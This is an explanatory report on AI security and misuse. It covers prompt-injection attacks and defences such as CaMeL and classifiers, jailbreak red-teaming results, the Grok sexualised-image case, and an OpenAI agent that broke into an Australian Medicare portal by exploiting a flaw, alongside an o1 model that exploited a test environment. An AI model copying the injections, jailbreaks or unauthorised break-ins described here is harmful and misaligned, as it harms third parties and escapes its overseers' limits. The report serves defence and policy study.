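The models in the competition are about a year old, and their developers have since released stronger ones. There is some evidence that newer generations resist attacks better. On 2,679 attacks collected from the competition, Gemini 3 Pro failed 16% of the time, compared with 45% for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This comparison overstates the improvement, because some of the attacks were selected for having succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and none were written for Gemini 3 Pro. The competition may also make some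 models look weaker than they are in normal use, because most ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. Attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded slightly less often with reasoning on (30%) than with it off (35%).

It is much less clear how often attackers use prompt injection against real people. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports that during 2025 prompt injection went from an academic subject to a recurring cause of incidents in working products. Many of the best-known cases, though, are demonstrations by researchers. In June 2025, Aim Security showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak a company's internal data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

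Other people have used the technique in earnest, for smaller gains than stolen data. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 academic preprints with hidden instructions telling any AI reviewer to praise the paper. Their authors were trying to influence real reviewers who relied on AI.

There appears to be no public count of injections comparable to Charlotin's database of invented court cases. A false citation stays in the court file, where an opponent can look it up, but a successful injection may leave only an ordinary-looking answer and a long log of tool calls that few users read. The lack of a count is therefore weak evidence that attacks are rare.

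### Training and filtering

One defence is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. OpenAI researchers described this in 2024 as an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from web pages or emails has no authority of its own. Developers write or generate many examples in which lower-ranked text contradicts a higher-ranked instruction, and reward the model for following the higher-ranked one. After such training, Priya's agent should treat the line about soup as part of the email's content, and either summarise or ignore it.

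Differences in training probably explain much of the gap between 0.5% and 8.5%, so this work has been worthwhile. But the model still learns a tendency rather than a fixed rule. Participants in the competition also beat an open-weight model that Meta had trained specifically to resist injections. Ranking also becomes ambiguous when a user wants the agent to follow outside instructions. If Priya writes "do what my accountant asks", the agent must work out which requests in the email come from the accountant and which of those Priya would accept.

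Detectors are a second line of defence. A separate program, often a smaller language model, scans incoming text and blocks anything that looks like an injection. *Beyond guardrails*, a post on the software company Red Hat's engineering blog, points out that an attacker can disguise an instruction so that the small model fails to recognise it but the main model still understands and follows it. A detector as capable as the main model would close this gap, but it would make every request slower and more expensive.

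Detectors also raise false alarms. As an invented example, suppose one document in 10,000 contains an injection, and a detector catches 95% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every real attack it caught. Users who see that many warnings will probably start to ignore them.

Developers can also mark outside text more clearly, for instance by enclosing it in tags. David C recommends this to make attacks harder. But he warns against lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always reword, and against any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

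Many papers on defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks had reported attack success rates close to zero. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The original tests had mainly used attacks that were not tailored in this way.

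A defence that stops amateurs is still worth having, because most people who hide instructions in an email will not have the skill or time of that research team. But a company cannot rely on a published success rate unless the testers tried hard to beat the defence, and a buyer usually has no way of knowing whether they did.

Guardrails also have a theoretical limit. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends the reasoning Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show the limits of any finite set of mathematical axioms. If a developer adds a rule to close one gap, another gap remains. The proof establishes that a successful prompt exists, but not how long an attacker would need to find it. Vassilev therefore recommends constant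 red teaming and frequent updates to make attacks too expensive for most people, as well as plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

### Designs that limit the damage

An instruction cannot make an agent use a tool that its software doesn't provide. Some defences therefore leave the model as it is and restrict what the system around it can do. The simplest is to give an agent only the access it needs for the task. David C endorses a stricter rule, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. The programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista worked out this rule in an online discussion. Under it, Priya's agent could not search her bank statements while reading a stranger's email, because the stranger couldn't search them either.

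The rule is easy to understand, but it excludes much of what makes agents useful. For example, people want an agent to read an invoice from outside and then check it against their own records. Some companies instead ask a person to approve each risky step. This works as long as the person reads the requests, but someone who approves dozens a day may stop reading them.

CaMeL ("capabilities for machine learning"), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to keep more of the agent's usefulness. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two language models, one that plans and another that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends the design, describes how the parts fit together. Suppose Priya asks her agent to summarise the accountant's latest email and send the summary to her brother Tom.

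1. The planning model receives only Priya's request, which the system trusts. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: fetch the latest email from the accountant, get a summary of it, find Tom's address in Priya's contacts, and send him the summary.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs this program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When the program needs the summary, the interpreter passes the email to the reading model, which has no tools. The reading model returns a piece of text, and the interpreter stores it as a variable. The planning model never reads the email.
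4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, stating where the value came from and who may read it. The designers call these records capabilities.
5. Before each tool call, a security policy, also written as ordinary code, examines the call, the values in it and their records. It then allows or denies the call.

If the email contains a hidden request for Priya's bank statements, the reading model may well treat it as a legitimate instruction, but it can only return text. The program contains no step that fetches bank statements, and the planning model cannot add one in response because it never receives the email.

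Separating the two models protects the sequence of steps but not the data that pass through them. Suppose Priya had asked the agent to send a contract to the address given in the email. An attacker who changed that address would receive the contract without altering the plan. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of the problem capabilities are meant to address. The record shows that the address came from an untrusted email, so a policy can block sending a private file there. How well this works depends on the policies, which somebody has to write for every tool.

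CaMeL limits what an agent does, but it can't ensure that what the agent reports is true. It would not necessarily keep the soup recipe out of the summary, because the recipe is only text inside a variable and no policy forbids it. An attacker could use the same gap to falsify a summary, for example by changing the tax deadline, and Priya might then act on the wrong date herself.

Separating the planning model from untrusted text also doesn't work for some tasks. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) gives the example of tasks whose steps are written in untrusted text. If Priya asks her agent to follow the instructions on a supplier's web page, the planning model would have to read the page to know what to do, so it would no longer be separated from that text.

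### What CaMeL costs

Researchers usually use AgentDojo, a standard set of office and personal errands with injections planted in the data, to measure how much a defence reduces the number of tasks an agent completes. CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) also describes the reduction as comparatively modest and finds CaMeL much more secure than several simpler defences, such as marking outside text or limiting the available tools.

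CaMeL can reduce usefulness far more when the model is weaker. In *AutoDojo* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, completed 63.2% of tasks without a defence and only 28.1% with CaMeL. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 50.4% to 0.3% in one set of tests and from 34.7% to 0.3% in another. The loss of usefulness is probably larger because the planning model has to write a correct program before seeing any of the data, which is hard for a small model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* predicts that the loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. If so, companies that can afford the strongest models will lose little usefulness by using CaMeL, while those using cheap models will be tempted to leave it off.

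The low attack rates also call for some caution, given what happened to the 12 earlier defences. Researchers have mostly tested CaMeL and similar designs on fixed collections of injections, and an attacker who studied the policies might find a gap in one. The evidence for these designs is still better than the evidence for detectors, because their main protection comes from how the software passes data around. Programmers can inspect this, and it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

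### American work on agent standards

In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, asked the public for advice on securing AI agents. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) warns that agents may be open to hijacking and names indirect prompt injection among the threats. CAISI is concerned that insecure agents could endanger public safety, undermine consumer confidence, and "curb adoption of the latest AI innovations". It asks, among other things, how well defences work at the level of the model and of the surrounding system, how a company could undo an agent's unwanted actions, and what developers should tell the firms that build on their models.

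In February NIST followed with a programme to develop standards for agents. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity here means a way for a website or another agent to verify which agent it is dealing with and whom that agent is acting for. On the programme's page, *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), NIST promises voluntary guidelines, and security evaluations that would also help consumers compare products.

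NIST's official argument for acting on this weakness is mainly commercial, since it wants businesses to use agents and sees insecurity as an obstacle. The case for binding rules would rest more on harm to people who never chose the agent, such as Priya's clients, whose letters are also in her inbox.

The replies supported NIST's reasoning. In NIST's own overview, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats hold back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They saw a role for government in giving practical guidance, helping companies share information and promoting standards.

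Many of the respondents sell agents or security products, so their view that customers are worried is well informed, but they also stand to gain from standards that reassure those customers. *Agent Security RFI*, a submission from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank without the same commercial interest, similarly argues that without mature frameworks, companies will either hold back from using agents or press ahead until there is a serious breach.

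*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), from the Technology Policy Institute, another Washington think tank, reviewed more than 80 of the submissions. It found that respondents regarded indirect prompt injection as the leading threat and considered defences inside the model insufficient. Several companies and industry groups, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, wanted at least one layer outside the model that enforces fixed rules. As in the research, the most common proposals were limited permissions, isolation and monitoring, and few respondents were willing to rely on the model refusing. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing security frameworks to agents rather than write a separate one.

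On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft guide to attacks on machine learning and defences against them, with a new focus on agents. Comments are open until 18 December. By the release, NIST had started using the term "super intelligence" for AI in its documents, and CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The draft is meant to give engineers and regulators common terms and imposes no duties. Shared definitions are still useful because two attack success rates are hard to compare if one counts only hidden attacks and the other counts every harmful action.

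### Who gains from a standard

ACT, a trade association for app makers, told NIST that guidance written with the biggest cloud companies in mind could lock out small firms. CaMeL's results with a cheap model suggest that a standard requiring a similar design could have this effect. A company with a leading model would lose little performance, but a small firm using a cheap model might be left with a product that fails most of its tasks.

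Wallsten and Oh Lam take the concern seriously but don't think it is a major problem now. The companies that replied to NIST work on many parts of an agent system, and no part is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to decide the outcome. Wallsten and Oh Lam see more danger in NIST choosing a particular technology. Several firms are promoting their own designs for agent identity, and if NIST chooses one, everyone else will have to build around it.

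They also doubt that a voluntary standard will stay voluntary. A court may use it to decide whether a company took reasonable care, a government department may require it from suppliers, and an insurer may ask about it before selling cover. Guidance is therefore closer to regulation than it looks, and industry groups have less reason to be reassured by voluntary standards. In its submission, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026) warns that overly prescriptive or blanket rules could hold back useful agents without making anyone much safer.

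A standard can reduce both problems by specifying a result and leaving the design open. It might require, for instance, that text from an unknown sender can never cause an agent to send private files outside the company. A large firm could meet this requirement with something like CaMeL. A small firm could meet it by giving the agent that reads outside email no way to send files, which costs very little to build. A standard that set a maximum attack success rate would be much harder to enforce fairly, because the rate depends heavily on who does the attacking.

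David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises developers to assume that an attacker who controls what a model reads can make it use any tool it has, and to design for that. He adds that a language model may be the wrong technology for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The NCSC's concern comes partly from the history of SQL injection, which programmers first described in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, after most websites had come to use databases but before most developers had protected them, and it took a decade of breaches to change the defaults. Companies are now at a similar stage in connecting language models to email, files and payment systems, but they have no complete fix to adopt later, as developers did for SQL injection with parameterised queries.

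## Sexualised images from Grok and the limits of misuse safeguards

In misuse, unlike in prompt injection, the user wants the harmful result and somebody else suffers from it. In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs, some of them children, and Grok often complied. Other companies had safeguards that blocked such requests, so the case is about xAI's choices as well as what developers can do.

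### The scale of it

In late December, X added a button that let users edit any posted picture with Grok. Users could also reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly under her post.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images on X in eleven days, including about 23,000 of children. It based this on a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images Grok produced there in that period. The estimate for children implies only about 100 such images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and put the minimum at 1.8 million in nine days.

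The campaign group counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as "sexualised". It did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, so it could not tell how many people had consented. Some later accounts describe the images in stronger terms. Eunews (2026) describes the 3 million images as sexually explicit, and *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all 23,000 images of children as child sexual abuse material, a legal category that some of them may not meet. But even if only a tenth did, Grok would have made more than 2,000 illegal images of children in under two weeks.

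On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it announced that Grok's account on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whoever asked. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and one another, often telling it that the person had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second. In June, Wired still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026).

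### What the authorities did

Governments in Asia acted fastest. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines soon after. All three had restored access by early February, after assurances from the company. X made its main change within days of the first blocks and long before any regulator reached a decision, so the threat of losing access to whole countries probably had more effect than formal enforcement.

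Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that by mid-October the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and had not issued even provisional findings. Ofcom had found that some accounts without age checks could open pornography on X. This problem, which X fixed at once, was not directly related to the reports about Grok.

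British law also left a gap, because the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, provides search or produces pornographic material, as Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. Ofcom can therefore examine whether X did enough to stop the images from spreading, but in this investigation it cannot hold xAI responsible for letting Grok make them.

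The European Commission opened a case against X in January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. It has not reached a decision. Vergnolle, who studied X's three annual risk reports, found that none mentions Grok and that one classifies the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) reports that French police searched X's Paris office in February, in an investigation that covers Grok's images and several other matters. Investigating judges took over in May, after Musk failed to appear for questioning, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026).

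In the United States, California began an investigation in January, and Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November. *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls these the first state lawsuits against SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Virginia alleges that SpaceX, X and xAI misled consumers about Grok's safeguards, and it wants up to $2,500 per violation (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). Neither suit has produced a judgment. Clubic reports that SpaceX estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million when it filed to sell shares to the public.

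Since 2 December, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's consent. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that a provider can break the ban by selling a system made for this purpose, or by selling a general one without reasonable measures to prevent it from generating such material. Users who deploy a system for this purpose also break the law. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* says that the Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services.

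Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, had earlier told members of the European Parliament that existing laws were largely sufficient, according to Agence Europe's *Explicit ban on AI models that generate sexual deepfakes*. Vergnolle still doubts that adding new provisions is better than enforcing the old ones. That doubt is reasonable for X, which the Digital Services Act already covers, but less persuasive for small websites that only offer to undress people in images, because the act's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular such sites still accessible just after the ban began. A day or two is too short to judge a law, but blocking sites run from outside the EU will be difficult.

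### Whether anyone had to defeat a safeguard

Misuse can happen because a company has no safeguard against it, has deliberately made the safeguard loose, or has built the best one it could and somebody got past it. A law can require a company to add a missing safeguard that its competitors already use. It cannot sensibly require one that nobody will ever defeat, but it can require serious effort, monitoring and quick repairs.

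Most of the evidence suggests that Grok's safeguards were missing or loose. xAI had advertised a "spicy" mode for sexual content. In December users got the images by asking in ordinary words, without a jailbreak. When the Reuters reporters gave similar requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three refused. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when Grok had tens of millions of users, and concludes that its guardrails "were removed, or never built". No court has ruled on this, and some of the evidence comes from people suing xAI.

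The situation after January is less clear. Clubic notes that guides to getting round the new limits circulate openly, which suggests that xAI had added some safeguards by then. But any such safeguards were weak, since they let through 45 of 55 direct requests from reporters who were not trying to defeat them.

The EU ban fits a case like Grok's well because it depends on whether a provider took adequate technical measures. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples. The ban will be harder to apply to companies that took such measures and still failed to prevent misuse. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and useful guidelines would specify how much testing counts as adequate.

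### Four layers of defence

Developers who take misuse seriously use several safeguards together, an approach that engineers call defence in depth.

The earliest layer of safeguards is the training data, because a model that has never seen certain material is worse at producing it. Thorn, a child-protection organisation, recommends that developers remove abuse images from their data and keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content, because image models can combine things they learned separately. *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok* (Jonniaux, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which an abuse victim accuses xAI of training Grok on images of that abuse. The claim is unproven, but if it succeeds, changing a filter will not be a sufficient remedy.

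The next safeguard is refusal training, in which developers show the model many harmful requests paired with refusals, along with harmless requests that it should answer. As with training against prompt injection, the model learns only a tendency, so it can still comply with some harmful requests.

Classifiers are separate models that check a system's inputs and outputs. In an image tool, one classifier could check whether the user has uploaded a photograph of a real person and asked for less clothing, and another could check the generated image before anyone sees it. The output check matters because it doesn't depend on how the user worded the request.

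Finally, the company can monitor accounts. A single odd request is weak evidence of misuse, but someone who sends hundreds of requests that get blocked is probably looking for a gap in the safeguards, and the company can suspend their account or report them to the police.

Layered safeguards often miss the same harmful requests. Three layers that each miss 10% would together miss only 0.1% if their mistakes were independent, but a disguised request that gets past one model often gets past another, and an adaptive attack can target every layer at once. McKenzie and colleagues at the research group FAR.AI showed this in *STACK* (2025) with a combination of input and output classifiers. The combination stopped every attempt with an existing attack, but an attack designed for layered defences succeeded 71% of the time.

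### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of classifiers, in work on requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A language model uses the list to write large numbers of example requests and answers in many styles and languages, and the developers use these examples to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier scores an answer while the main model is still writing it, so it can stop the answer partway. If a new danger appears, the developers can change the list and generate new examples.

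The researchers mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to a whole set of forbidden questions. Someone trying to build a weapon would need many correct answers, so a method that keeps working is worth much more to them than one success.

Researchers offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype system, a model guarded by classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed a lot of computing power. The team then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-written attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a system of this kind to the public for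 a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions. Four participants got through all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its classifiers read the question and the answer together, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A check that needs very little compute screens all traffic using signals from inside the main model, and passes only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more.

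| | Prototype | Practical version (2025) | Successor (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human red teaming | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours | Over 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One | None |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | Too many for normal use | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | About 0.05% |
| Extra computing cost | High | 23.7% | About 1% |

The clearest progress is that strong classifiers have become less expensive and wrongly refuse fewer requests. At 100 million requests a day, the 2025 version would have wrongly refused about 380,000 more than the model alone, while its successor would refuse about 50,000. It is now harder for a company to argue that strong classifiers are too expensive or too annoying for its customers.

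The evidence that the successor is also harder to defeat is weaker. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, which is a good result. But they spent less than half as many hours as the public spent on the 2025 version, and a single person in that larger effort found a universal jailbreak. The groups also differed in skill, so the hours are not directly comparable.

These results don't apply directly to sexual images. One picture is enough to harm the person in it, so counting universal jailbreaks is the wrong way to measure a safeguard here. If users had made 3 million requests for sexualised images and a safeguard had missed 4.4% of them, Grok would still have produced 132,000. The total would probably have been much lower, because most people would have given up after a refusal or two. A safeguard that stops casual users therefore prevents most of the harm from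 this kind of misuse.

### How much effort an attack takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compared two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, in the later one.

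The institute had nevertheless found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. Protection was also uneven across companies and kinds of request, and it was among the strongest against biological misuse. Seven hours is a single working day for an expert, but most people would need much longer and many would never succeed. The added effort therefore probably keeps out a large share of would-be attackers, though nobody has measured how large.

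Automation may undo some of this progress. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), Davies and colleagues at the institute report an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had held up well against people. Hours of human red teaming are therefore a poor guide to how a safeguard will perform against an automated attack. The attack set off many warnings before it succeeded, so a company that monitors patterns across requests would have had a good chance of noticing it. This makes account monitoring more important than looking at each conversation separately would suggest.

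### Open-weight models

Classifiers and account monitoring run on the developer's computers, so somebody who downloads an open-weight model can run it without either, and the developer will never know what they ask for. Refusal training comes with the weights, but users can train it away. In 2023, Qi and colleagues used ten examples and less than $0.20 to undo most of the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI could respond by screening what customers upload. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this, nor can it recall copies that people have already downloaded.

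Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive retraining. Tamirisa and colleagues (*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024) simulated retraining attacks while training the model and rewarded it for remaining safe afterwards. In their tests, the safeguards held through hundreds of steps of retraining. But Qi, Wei and colleagues (*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, 2024) found that small changes to the tests, sometimes only a different random seed, could make the protection fail.

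Filtering the training data has worked better. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier methods withstood, and the filtering did not make them noticeably worse at other subjects. They could still use the missing information if someone put it in the prompt. The models were also small, and larger ones may work out more of what the filter removed.

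Filtering training data is less promising for sexual images than for weapons knowledge. Detailed text about weapons is scarce, so an attacker may struggle to find enough to restore what was removed, whereas adult pornography is widely available online. Stability AI removed explicit pictures from the training data of its open image model Stable Diffusion 2 in 2022, and many users stayed with the previous version.

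Outside the big platforms, the law has to reach the people who turn open models into products. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Targeted and Ignored* that the EU ban should cover the misuse of open-weight models, and that the app stores, payment firms and hosting companies that undressing sites depend on should have duties too. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and report that 50, including about one in six of the women, are "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. But only eight members, all women, had manipulated images online at the time. Others appeared on pages that linked to an undressing tool beside their portrait, or in search results for material that may never have existed. The pages with links are still good evidence for the proposal, because they show businesses advertising the abuse of a particular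 person, and payment firms can refuse to serve those businesses.

### Lawful expression and the responsibility of users

Musk described the British government's response to Grok as an excuse for censorship. A serious version of this objection is that safeguards also block lawful requests, and a company that fears a large fine will block more than the law requires. A classifier trained on weapons may block a biology student's question. An image filter may block a request from an artist or a satirist, and it can't detect whether the person in a photograph agreed to the edit.

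The strength of this objection depends on what the safeguard covers. A rule against undressing real people in photographs prevents very little lawful expression, mostly adults editing pictures of themselves, which they can do in other ways. The rule doesn't require a ban on all nudity. Musk said in January that Grok should allow some nudity of imaginary adults but not of real people, so xAI evidently considered that distinction workable. The objection is stronger for text, where the same facts may help both a student and a poisoner. The drop in wrong refusals to about 0.05% answers much of the objection for text, but that figure is an average, and the rate may be much higher for people who work in biology.

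The other objection is that the user commits the wrong, so the law should punish the user. X took this position in early January, when it warned that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as people who upload it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). In July xAI sued a 67-year-old man in Texas whom it accuses of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children (24matins, *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI*, 2026). Someone who uses Grok this way deserves punishment, and nobody holds a camera maker responsible for every photograph taken with its cameras.

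But xAI, unlike a camera maker, could have checked every image before Grok posted it. Prosecution comes after the harm, usually only once the victim has found the image, and often against an anonymous account in another country. Courts also cannot handle millions of images made in eleven days. Shultz and colleagues note that American and British law now requires platforms to take down such images within 48 hours, by which time thousands of people may have copied them.

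Punishing users is most useful where safeguards are least effective, such as when someone runs an altered open-weight model at home. No provider can refuse the request, so criminal law may be the only deterrent. When a company runs the model, it can prevent most of the harm without giving up much, so it is hard to see why victims should have to rely on the police instead.

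## An AI agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. The website belongs to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Nobody had asked the agent to break in, and there is no public sign that an outsider had planted instructions for it to find. As far as anyone knows, it took no personal records. Within five months, the government had nevertheless promised a regulator and compulsory incident reports, and was considering a new criminal offence.

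### From the break-in to the announcement

The fullest account comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, at a senator's request. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) goes through them day by day. The agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI normally puts on its public models. It first tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. Between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June, it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, an online portal for Medicare figures, and got in through a flaw in the site. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* gives the date as 18 June, which was still the date in California.

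OpenAI later told the agency that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. The agent also retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, other personal information or login details, deleted anything, or created a way to regain access. The Straits Times' headline *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system database* (2026) therefore suggests a worse breach than the evidence supports. But most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI itself.

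| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal. | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident. | 54 at most |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia. | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email. | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw. | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learn of it. | 92 |
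| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public. | 96 |

OpenAI found the break-in by searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It says it learned of the Medicare incident only in August, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). OpenAI therefore told the agency between 29 and 40 days after learning of the incident.

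Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, not just Medicare's portal. By early October, the company had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents.

### Why an agent goes round a barrier

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the task is to report on medical spending and the score depends on how complete the figures are, an attempt that gets the figures through a security flaw scores as well as one that finds them in a published table, and better than one that reports that the figures are not public. The agent also learns from thousands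 of other tasks to keep trying when a link is dead or a program crashes. A server's refusal looks much like those obstacles, and the agent may treat it the same way unless training teaches it the difference.

Penalising break-ins during training helps only if somebody notices them. Let finishing the task score 1 and giving up score 0. If a forbidden route works with probability s, and the overseers notice the attempt with probability d and then subtract a penalty c, the expected score from trying it is

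s − d · c

Training discourages the attempt only if c is greater than s/d. With invented values of s = 0.2 and d = 0.01, the penalty has to be more than 20 times the reward for finishing. If the overseers notice half of all attempts, a penalty of more than 0.4 times the reward is enough. OpenAI took weeks to find the June break-in, so its chance of noticing one as it happened was presumably low. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" create a similar incentive to guess.

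This is the most likely explanation of what happened in June, but it has not been established. It fits earlier behaviour. In its 2024 system card for the o1 models, OpenAI described a security exercise in which the computer the model was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured part of the test environment, used it to restart the target, and read the answer from there.

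Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes an Australian government media release that called the system "a rogue AI agent". On the public record, the agent was still working on its assigned task, by means that nobody had approved, although "rogue" suggests it had aims of its own. The breach is therefore weak evidence for the UN panel's graver concern, that agents may adopt goals of their own. It still isn't very reassuring, because when the first agency's site kept the agent out, it looked for another way to the data, which a human researcher would know was crossing a line.

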